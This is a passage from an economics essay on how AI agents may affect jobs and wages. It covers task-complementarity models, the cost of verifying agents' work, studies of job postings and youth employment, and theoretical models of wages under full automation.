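The count of 100 tasks treats each task as separate, but many jobs fail if one part goes wrong. Michael Kremer's O-ring model (1993) takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one weak task reduces the value of everything else. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) use this idea in *O-Ring Automation* to argue that automating part of a job can raise the pay of the person who does the rest. In their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the remaining ones and do them better.

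Suppose a project has ten tasks and is worth $1,000 if all are done perfectly. A worker spends one hour on each and achieves a quality of 0.9, so the project is worth $1,000 × 0.9^10, or $349. Then agents take over nine of the tasks and do each at a quality of 0.98. The worker spends all ten hours on the remaining task, a difficult negotiation with the client, and reaches 0.99. The project is now worth $1,000 × 0.98^9 × 0.99, or $825.

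| Who does the work | Project's value | What the firm loses without the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Worker does all ten tasks | $349 | $349 |
| Agents do nine and can't do the tenth | $825 | $825 |
| Agents do nine and could do the tenth at a quality of 0.5 | $825 | $409 |
| Agents do nine and could do the tenth at a quality of 0.98 | $825 | $8 |

*The figures leave out the cost of the agents and assume that the firm can't hire another worker.*

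Automating nine tasks more than doubles the worker's value to the firm. Once agents can also do the tenth well, ten hours of human work add only $8, too little for any employer to pay a living wage. If an index counted the job as 90% automated after the first nine tasks, a reader would conclude that the worker had lost most of her value just when it was highest. Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect measures that add up the exposed tasks to overstate displacement in jobs like this one. Those measures would be more accurate for a job made of separate tasks, such as answering unrelated customer emails.

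The number of jobs can still fall. Suppose the firm has ten such workers and ten projects. It could keep all ten people, each spending ten hours on one negotiation, and produce $8,250. Or it could keep one person, who spends an hour on each negotiation at a quality of 0.9, and produce $7,500. The other nine workers add about $83 each, down from $349 before automation. They keep their jobs only if the firm finds many more projects, or if the negotiation needs so much attention that an hour isn't enough. Gans makes a similar point about a May 2026 claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. That could mean a better service with more customers, or less legal work for fewer lawyers.

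Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on what happens when software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping. The clerk is left to handle exceptions, solve problems and deal with clients. Fewer people can do that job, so wages may rise while employment falls. The plumbing supplier's bookkeeper might benefit, since she already knows which customers need careful handling, but a trainee might not.

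The same multiplication that protects the worker also gives a firm that has automated her other nine tasks more reason to try automating the tenth. Raising the tenth task's quality by 0.1 adds $39 to the project's value when the other nine each have a quality of 0.9, and $83 when they each have a quality of 0.98. aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds that bringing AI into an organisation is costly, so firms are more likely to do it when they can automate a whole job, and jobs with few tasks are the easiest to automate completely. The O-ring argument is convincing as long as a human bottleneck remains, but it gives no reason to think that one always will.

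### Will checking become the bottleneck?

Checking what agents have done may be one lasting bottleneck. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying that work depends on human time and attention. The first widely used AI products produced things that people could check in seconds, such as chatbot replies and short pieces of code. As agents take on longer and riskier work, checking takes more expertise, and mistakes may not show up for months. How much useful work agents can do would then depend on how much of it people can verify.

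Part of this follows from the replacement rule. As the agent's cost falls towards zero, the break-even rate approaches r/H, and almost all the remaining expense is checking. But longer tasks also cost more when people do them. If checking always takes a tenth as long as doing the work, at the same hourly rate, r/H stays at 10% however long the task is, and checking never prevents automation. Checking becomes a tighter bottleneck only if its cost grows faster than the human price.

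How much longer checking takes as tasks get longer probably varies by field. In mathematics, Lean keeps the human effort of checking low however long the proof is. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, the three judges together spent about 5% as long evaluating a deliverable as a professional took to complete the median project, but they could compare it with the professional's version, which an employer normally wouldn't have. Checking a bookkeeper's month could take proportionally much longer, because spotting an invoice in the wrong account may require finding out what the firm bought and why, which is most of the original work. Catalini and colleagues offer a theory but don't measure how verification costs grow with the length of a task.

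Agents could relieve the bottleneck by checking each other. The critic agent in the Remote Labor Index improved the deliverables, so it can raise p. Using an agent to decide what to accept is riskier. The Center's automated judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, so it must have accepted at least 12% of the projects that people rejected, and those made up at least 65% of the work it approved. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval came closer to human judgment, agreeing with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking AI produces false confidence, because agents can share blind spots. When a missed error would do little harm, it might be enough for people to check a random sample of the work.

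Automation could also reduce the supply of human checkers. Accountants learn to spot suspicious entries partly by making thousands of ordinary ones. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "Missing Junior Loop." In their account, each firm saves money by automating its trainees' work, but the profession later runs short of experts. They think practice in AI-driven simulations could replace some of the lost experience.

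Whether a firm pays for checking depends on who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Nobody can sue an agent, so the loss falls on the employer, the customer, the developer or an insurer, depending on the contract and the law. Suppose the employer in the freelance example uses Fable 5.2's work unchecked. If customers bear the whole cost of bad work and keep buying, the employer pays $150 per project instead of $600, even though 59% of the work is unacceptable. If the employer bears the cost, skipping the check loses money once the average bad result costs more than about $770. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for such damage, because otherwise careless firms can undercut careful ones.

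They also expect companies to start guaranteeing agents' work, taking on the liability for a fee. Insurance would protect a small firm from one ruinous mistake, but it wouldn't make an unreliable agent cheap. If 59% of the work is bad, a checker misses 12% of that, and each miss costs $5,000, the insurer has to charge about $350 per project just to cover its payouts. Adding the cost of the agent and of professionals to redo the work the checker rejects brings the total to about $810, more than the $600 the professional charges.

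## Have agents changed jobs and pay so far?

Employers had not replaced workers with agents on a large scale by the autumn of 2026. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have a job is near a record high, and most studies find that AI has had little effect on total employment. Hiring has changed more. Companies whose shares do well when agents spread have advertised fewer jobs, and young people have lost ground in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Researchers disagree about how much of this change AI has caused, and nearly all of their studies cover AI in general, not agents.

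### Job postings and share prices

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) inferred each firm's exposure to agents from its share price, because few companies publish how much they use them. The paper began with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the tokens used worldwide. It counted the tokens in a response as agentic if the response ended with the model calling a tool, for example to run code or read a file. By this count, the agentic share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

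For each of 1,784 listed American companies, they then fitted an equation to 26 weeks of data:

firm's return = α + β × (growth in agentic tokens) + γ × (market return) + error

The paper calls β the firm's agentic beta. It is high if the firm's shares do better than the market's movement would predict in weeks when the use of agents grows quickly. The paper then compares the betas with 34.8 million job advertisements. A firm whose beta was one standard deviation above average posted 2.11% fewer jobs over the next six months, and 3.20% fewer over nine months, than a similar firm with an average beta. A beta for AI use in general didn't predict fewer postings once the calculation included the agentic beta.

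Investors might have spotted firms that were about to slow their hiring anyway. To reduce this problem, Borri and colleagues fixed each firm's beta just before September 29, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent that could work on its own for longer. Before the release, they found no significant difference in posting growth between firms with high and low betas. Over the six months after it, firms with a beta one standard deviation higher had 4.73% fewer postings, but advertised wages did not fall.

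Nearly all of the decline was in jobs for less experienced people.

| Type of posting | Effect over six months |
|---|---|
| All | −4.2% |
| Senior | −0.4% (not significant) |
| Not senior | −4.5% |
| Asks for six or more years' experience | +1.5% (not significant) |
| Asks for less than six years' experience | −4.9% |
| Expects the worker to use AI tools | −0.2% (not significant) |
| Doesn't mention AI tools | −5.2% |

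*Effect of an agentic beta one standard deviation higher, from Borri and colleagues. These estimates also allow for exposure to AI in general, which lowers the overall figure from 4.73% to 4.15%.*

Fewer postings don't necessarily mean fewer jobs. A firm can hire several people through one advertisement or advertise a job it doesn't intend to fill. Even if every posting led to one hire, the effect on employment would be small at first. A firm with 1,000 staff that normally replaces 200 leavers a year would make about five fewer hires in six months, equal to 0.5% of its workforce. Comparing firms also can't give a national total for jobs lost, because people one company doesn't hire may find work at another. The sample excludes privately held companies and public-sector employers.

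The beta measures how investors react, not what a firm does with agents. If agents were ruining a company, its shares would fall as agents spread, so it would rank among the least exposed firms in the study. Still, the beta does seem to reflect something about agents, because high-beta firms are 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the next six months, against an average of 5.5%.

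But some of the results don't fit with agents taking over tasks. Postings fell by 2.80% in production and transport, slightly more than the 2.27% in management and professional work, and the decline was not significantly larger in occupations whose tasks overlap most with AI's abilities. The gap also didn't grow as agents spread. It was 7.6% in January 2026 and 5.4% in June, although agentic tokens on OpenRouter rose thirteenfold in between. High-beta firms may have cut back on all kinds of hiring because they expected agents to save labour later, or for some other reason that also affected their shares.

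### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records are more direct evidence because they count people in jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which depends on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up substantially. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

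The gap grew mainly because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Base pay barely changed. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or rose where they use it more as a collaborator. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice.

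On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13% and 16%, which were adjusted for changes in each firm's overall employment, so comparing the 13% with the 19% mixes two measures.

A gap this large for young people can occur with little change in total employment. In a similar ADP sample in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), workers aged 22 to 25 hold 7.4% of the jobs, and the two most exposed groups of occupations employ 66% of workers of all ages. If young workers are spread across occupations like everyone else, the missing workers amount to only about 1% of all jobs (7.4% × 66% × 0.21). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

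It is less clear that AI caused the gap. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after American interest rates rose in March 2022 but before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work, which makes it harder to train new staff, but the gap persisted when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work.

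Other checks weaken the result. The gap shrinks when the analysis accounts for the education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their findings as early warning signs and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. The findings are even weaker evidence about agents, since the gap opened while most people used AI as a chatbot.

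### Unemployment and new graduates

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) also found that the problem is getting hired. Since late 2022, American unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find jobs, not because more are leaving or losing them. SIEPR found no such difference, with unemployment rising by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed. Exposure can be scored in several ways, which may explain part of the disagreement.

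The evidence on graduates also looks contradictory. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in June, July and August, when a new class enters the market, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Yet *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that new graduates in the most exposed subjects were 5 percentage points less likely to find work at first and earned 13% less.

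Both could be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers graduates of all subjects, so losses in a few would have little effect on it. Part of the fall in earnings also came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, and an accounting graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed.

### Studies that find little effect

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the mix of occupations in the American workforce. If AI were eliminating some kinds of work, the mix should change unusually fast. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes the Lab's first results, which cover the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and show no unusually fast change. An update on October 14, 2026 still found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is good evidence against mass displacement, but the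 mix would hardly change if there were a shortfall equal to 1% of jobs, all among people in their early twenties.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a better test of whether AI is responsible. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this in Denmark and found the same pattern by age as in the United States, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the pattern was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Danish workers who adopted AI spent their time differently, but their employment, hours and earnings did not change. These results seriously weaken the claim that AI caused the gap, because the effect should be strongest in the firms that use AI most.

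The objection may not hold, because comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't would miss two effects. A firm may stop hiring before it adopts AI because it expects to use it later. A firm that never adopts AI may lose customers to one that does, and then hire less.

Studies of American firms that adopted AI disagree. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment fell sharply at these firms relative to others, while senior employment hardly changed. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), who used spending records from the payments company Ramp, found that employment grew by 10% in the two years after a firm adopted AI. But a growing company tends to buy more software, so the growth may have led to the adoption. Ramp's customers also include unusually many technology firms. A sceptical review by Brookings finds the overall evidence inconclusive and claims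 of harm to particular groups premature.

### Pay and the labour share

AI could also lower pay without reducing employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations where people use Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The estimated decline was 24.3% for service workers, while top earners had no significant loss.

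The other evidence on pay doesn't support this. Base pay in the ADP records and wages in job advertisements have not fallen with exposure to AI. A 24.3% decline is also so large that something besides AI probably contributed to it.

Labour's share of income has been falling since before ChatGPT. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the counterpart, capital's share, and describes its rise as the continuation of a long-running trend. It still rates this rise as strong evidence of an AI-driven transformation, a rating it gives to only two of its 12 indicators. Seven show no evidence, including the growth of total factor productivity, which measures how much more an economy produces from the same labour and capital. If agents were already doing a large part of the country's work, productivity should be growing unusually fast.

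### The case that AI is creating jobs

The economics writer Noah Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, in September 2026 that AI is probably creating at least as many tasks for people as it takes over. He points out that software developers make up a growing share of the workforce even though AI writes much of their code, and that there are about as many translators as in 2022. He also cites a Census Bureau survey in which 10% of firms using AI said it did a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it had introduced a task nobody had been doing. But AI may be doing the new tasks too, so the 11% figure supports his argument less than it seems to.

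The largest number Smith cites is *The Economist*'s estimate that AI has created about a million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to it since mid-2023. The total combines 320,000 more jobs than trends would suggest in five industries that build and equip data centres with 730,000 more in professions close to AI, such as engineering and data science. But this method also attributes to AI any jobs above the trend that had other causes, and many of the construction jobs will last only as long as the building boom. The comparison with layoffs also leaves out people whom firms would have hired if not for AI.

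Nobody knows how many people have lost their jobs to AI. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers. About 3% reported losing a job to AI since 2023, 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. In a workforce of about 160 million, 3% would be nearly 5 million people, or 24 times the layoffs that *The Economist* cites. Workers may blame AI for losses it didn't cause, and many employers never announce a reason for layoffs. Other employers have a motive to name AI, and SIEPR reports that some of the layoffs attributed to it seem to free up cash for AI investment or undo over-hiring during the pandemic.

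Smith accepts that AI will eventually take over many occupations but expects people to keep others. He argues that AI would have to act much more independently to replace jobs wholesale, and that this would make it less reliable, so people would always have work keeping agents on track. Since 2025, however, agents have become both more independent and more accurate. They may still need supervision, as Smith expects, but supervision may not employ many people. Axiom's 31 contributors kept dozens of agents on track through a 15,000-page proof.

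### Adoption and profits

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely because the surveys' questions differ. The most conservative estimate, from the Census Bureau's survey, put the share of American businesses using AI at about 20% in mid-2026 and 25% by December, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees reported using AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% reported using it daily, whereas a firm that had handed whole jobs to agents would be using them all the time.

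Few firms see large effects. Only 5% of firms in the Census data SIEPR reviewed reported any change in employment because of AI, and gains were as common as losses. Four in five executives in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey saw no effect yet on headcount or productivity. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37% of companies, no more than before, reported some effect on operating profit. Machine Learning Times reports that, in a study by Anthropic, people used Claude for only 33% of tasks even in computing and mathematics, where AI could in theory do nearly all of them.

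### Why abilities have run ahead of effects

Radiology is the usual example of a job that AI was expected to replace but hasn't. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, because he expected AI to read scans better than they could within five or ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) notes that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check findings against the patient's history, judge how urgent they are, explain them and sign the report. In the book *Messy Jobs* (2026), which the article cites, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are similar bundles of tasks, which people have to do together.

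Demand for scans has also grown, partly because the population is ageing. If AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 20%, a hospital needs 25% more scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy. Neither the variety of a radiologist's tasks nor the growing demand for scans guarantees that the jobs will last. Imaging software could take over only one of those tasks, but if an agent could do all of them, growing demand would no longer protect radiologists' jobs.

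Firms can also shrink for some time without dismissing anyone. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and 15% of them leave each year. If agents let it manage with 10% fewer people, it can get there in eight months by not replacing those who leave. Nobody loses a job, but new applicants find no openings. This would produce much of what the studies show: fewer postings, longer job searches, and young people doing worse than their older colleagues. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. But a firm that needed only half its staff would take more than four years to shrink this way, and many firms would start dismissing people sooner.

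Studies that find no displacement by mid-2026 are weak evidence about the agents on sale at the end of that year. The main payroll study ends in June 2026, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November.

### How fast can organisations change?

Better agents may not affect jobs quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that can be checked and its performance on open-ended work.

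The personal computer is a good precedent for their view. Firms invested heavily in computers in the 1980s, but much of the economic return came only in the late 1990s, after they had bought new software, retrained staff and reorganised departments. Agents may require similar changes. Before an agent could keep the plumbing supplier's books, someone would have to write down which customers subtract the delivery charge, decide what the agent may pay without asking, and assign a person to check its work. Anthropic's shop became profitable only after staff had given the agent better tools and stricter rules.

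The opposing argument is that agents need much less reorganisation than earlier tools. Firms gained little from computers until people learned to use them, whereas agents take instructions in ordinary language and can operate the programs a firm already has. That is why Aschenbrenner expected his drop-in remote workers to spread quickly. New firms can also organise themselves around agents from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review. Agentic token use on OpenRouter grew about 200-fold in the year to September 2026.

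Those figures measure how quickly people start using AI, not how quickly it takes over their work. Agents also use more tokens per request. In a sample of OpenRouter's traffic, the average agent request used 48,282, about five times as many as one that involved neither agent tasks nor coding. The share of companies reporting an effect on profit has stayed flat, which fits the slower view better. If firms could reorganise easily, more of those using AI should be earning more from it by now.

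But hiring can react much sooner than the organisation of work. In the study by Borri and colleagues, the gap in postings was clear within about four months of Claude Code 2.0's release. A manager can leave a vacancy unfilled without reorganising anything, just because they believe an agent will soon be able to do the job. Some managers will be wrong about this, and Smith reports anecdotes of organisations that expected AI to replace many of their software engineers but ended up hiring many of them back, sometimes at higher pay.

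## What happens to wages if agents can do every task?

Economists have modelled economies in which machines can do all human work, including physical work, which is close to the full-replacement scenario. In most of these models, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Whether wages also fall depends on how fast the economy adds machines and on whether people have to compete with machines for land and energy.

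### What the computing costs

Suppose an agent needs α units of computing power to do what a person does in an hour, and each unit costs p. If the agent's work is as good and needs no supervision, an employer can buy an hour's worth of work for α × p. No employer will then pay a person more than that:

wage ≤ α × p

The limit applies even to employers who never use an agent, as with the $4,000 agent and the bookkeeper. In work that both people and agents do, the wage also can't stay far below the limit, because employers would hire people to save on computing, pushing the wage back up.

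If the agent that cost $300 a month in computing needed no accountant to check its work, the bookkeeper's pay could not exceed $300 a month, compared with about $4,100 today. That limit would keep falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a newer estimate, a factor of 13. If prices fell by a factor of 13 a year, $300 would become $23 after one year and less than $2 after two.

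Those prices come from a period when few employers used agents in place of workers. If most employers tried to do so at once, they would bid up the price of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at the same time. Working day and night, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks. The world has more than 3 billion workers. With cheaper models, the same memory would run billions of agents.

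A limit of $300 a month also doesn't determine how poor the bookkeeper would be, because many of the things she buys would become cheaper if agents did everyone else's work too. Working out what her pay would buy requires a model of the whole economy.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that a finite amount of computing power can replace a person in every kind of work, with robots where the work is physical, and that total computing power keeps growing without limit. In the model, competition also pays every input its marginal product, doubling all inputs doubles output, and computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

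The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, meaning that output can't keep rising unless the amount of this work also rises or its value grows without limit. Restrepo suggests producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science as examples. The economy can keep growing without expanding supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

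Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people can't supply an ever-growing amount of it. People may still work alongside them or keep some of the supplementary work. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes a simple sum:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Until agents can do every task, more machines make each worker more productive. After that, a worker adds only as much output as the computing power that could replace her, and her wage equals the value of that computing power.

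Suppose there are 100 workers, replacing each one takes 10 units of computing power, and a unit produces $3 an hour.

| Computing power (units) | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $6,000 | $30 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $30,000 | $30 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $300,000 | $30 | 1% |

The workers in the last row earn as much as those in the first, although their share of income has fallen from half to a hundredth. In an extension of the model where computing power also does scientific research, wages rise because better technology raises the value of everything, including an hour of human work. If computing power grew 20% a year and ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in the model), wages would grow by 10% a year and output by 30%.

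Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before the machines arrived. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. The argument covers workers as a group, so people with a scarce skill could still lose heavily. It also depends on the zone being self-sufficient. Restrepo accepts that it fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy, but expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of both.

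Restrepo raises the possibility that most human work might escape automation because it isn't important enough to replace, though Fortune (2026) presented this as the paper's argument. People would keep this supplementary work because they do it for less than the computing would cost, and machines would take it if wages rose above that cost.

How rough the transition is depends on what is in short supply. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, though each group of workers goes through periods of falling pay. If the know-how to automate jobs is scarce, every breakthrough spreads at once, and workers whose last task is automated take a sudden pay cut because their skill is no longer scarce. Late 2026 looked more like the second case, since a shortage of chips was not why agents failed Epoch's office tasks. But if agents did learn to do whole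 jobs, computing power could soon become the constraint.

### When automation outruns investment

Restrepo's model leaves out factories, vehicles and other ordinary capital. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, include it and reach a gloomier result. They divide work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing they require. Machines can do every task that requires less than a certain amount of computing, and that amount rises exponentially. In those tasks, one unit of capital does the same work as one unit of labour. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one does little to make up for doing too little of another.

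At first, people do only the tasks that machines can't, and automation raises their wages as long as the productivity gain outweighs the displacement. Eventually, so few human-only tasks remain that some people have to work in the automated ones. A unit of labour then earns only what a unit of capital earns, which is another form of the computing-cost limit. This happens before machines can do every task. If the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, it happens when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%.

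| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

*Calculated from Korinek and Suh's equations for an economy with ten times as much capital as labour and strongly complementary tasks (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2).*

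In this scenario, wages rise almost sevenfold, then fall by 85% as machines take over the next 8% of tasks, even though output keeps growing throughout. Decades of rising wages would therefore not be evidence that wages were safe from a later fall.

The table holds the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run, and the result depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining human-only tasks. If they take over 1% of those tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year. At 9%, wages grow by 18%. At 15%, investment can't keep up and wage growth drops to 6%, and above 18%, wages collapse and then stagnate. No large economy has sustained growth anywhere near 18%,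 so the exact thresholds mean little. The more important result is that faster automation helps workers up to a point and then hurts them.

Those results depend on there always being some tasks that only people can do. If those tasks run out, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In a simulation where this takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines have taken the last task. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. The starting values imply that wages end up about 64% lower and stay there while output grows 18% a year. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse there too, but start recovering around the ninth year.

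Workers in Restrepo's model could escape such a fall by setting up a zone without AI, but those in Korinek and Suh's model can't, because they need capital. In the simulations, the workers and their original capital produce 2.14 units of output. Once machines can do every task, renting that much capital costs 2.30 units, since its owners can earn more by using it elsewhere. The zone would go bankrupt even if it paid no wages. Real workers also depend on buildings, vehicles and equipment, so Korinek and Suh's model is more realistic on this point.

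### The comparative-advantage reply

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. The argument relies on comparative advantage, meaning what someone does best relative to the other things they could do. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals.

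Suppose a machine costs $1 an hour and can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals in that time. A person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine is far better at both, but it gives up two reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report, so the person has a comparative advantage in cooking. With plenty of machines, competition lowers the price of a report to 1 cent and a meal to 2 cents. The person would then choose to cook, because she can earn 4 cents an hour cooking and only 1 cent writing.

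Even at four cents an hour, she is no worse off than in a world without machines. Her hourly wage buys two meals, as many as she could have cooked for herself in that time, or four reports, when she could have written only one. Someone who can only write reports is much worse off, earning one cent an hour, enough for half a meal. Without machines, a report would have traded for two meals, because a cook gives up two meals to write one. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people have something to do, but their particular skill may still lose its value.

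Cooking also needs ingredients, which take land and energy to produce. Suppose the land needed for each meal could earn 10 cents as part of a data centre. A meal then costs 12 cents, and the cook has to work three hours to afford one. If data centres bid the price of that land up to 25 cents per meal, three meals a day cost 81 cents, or more than 20 hours of work. She still earns 4 cents an hour and still has a comparative advantage in cooking, but she can't live on that wage.

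Smith replies that AI is limited by the supply of computing power. In his example, an hour of computing power produces $1,000 of value when used as a doctor and $2,000 when used as an engineer. A human doctor who produces only $200 of value keeps her job as long as there is too little computing power to fill both roles. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2026 repost of the essay with clarifications, stresses that good jobs are possible but not guaranteed, and depend on such limits.

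In the cooking example, a cap on the number of machines greatly raises money wages. Suppose reports become so scarce that they sell for $10, and meals sell for $15. A machine earns $1,000 an hour writing and only $750 cooking, so all the machines write. The cook now earns $30 an hour instead of 4 cents, but that still buys two meals, and it buys three reports instead of four. The person who can only write reports gains a little, because $10 buys two thirds of a meal instead of half. The cap alone doesn't help the cook, but it does help her if it stops data centres from taking over the land and energy used to produce her meals, which is why Noahpinion now treats the essay as a case for limiting data centres.

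Smith also argues that AI can never become so abundant that this reasoning fails, because a richer society will always find more valuable uses for each unit of computing power. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, the value of each unit falls towards a constant as computing power grows, and machines end up producing some of everything essential, including whatever people are relatively good at. Smith is right if demand for computing power grows faster than supply. He points out that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. But the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling much faster than factory costs have been rising, so the evidence to date favours Restrepo.

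### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and it didn't save them. Smith explains that they lost because they took up urban land and human time that had become more valuable elsewhere. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that human wages could fall below the cost of staying alive for the same kind of reason. The argument uses a standard equation for output:

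Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is labour, including agents that can replace people; K is capital; W is land or another input that nobody can make more of; and A is technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. The wage equals labour's marginal product, so it is proportional to A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c.

Suppose the exponents on labour, capital and land are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If agents increase the labour supply tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21%, because only land stays fixed. Labour and capital would both have to grow a thousandfold to halve wages, and technology that doubled productivity would cancel the loss. Barnett accepts that technology could outpace this effect for many years. But he expects progress to slow eventually, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years,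 far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Without AI, subsistence sets a floor under wages. If pay falls below it, people starve, labour becomes scarcer and pay recovers. With agents in the labour force, the floor drops to an agent's running costs, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

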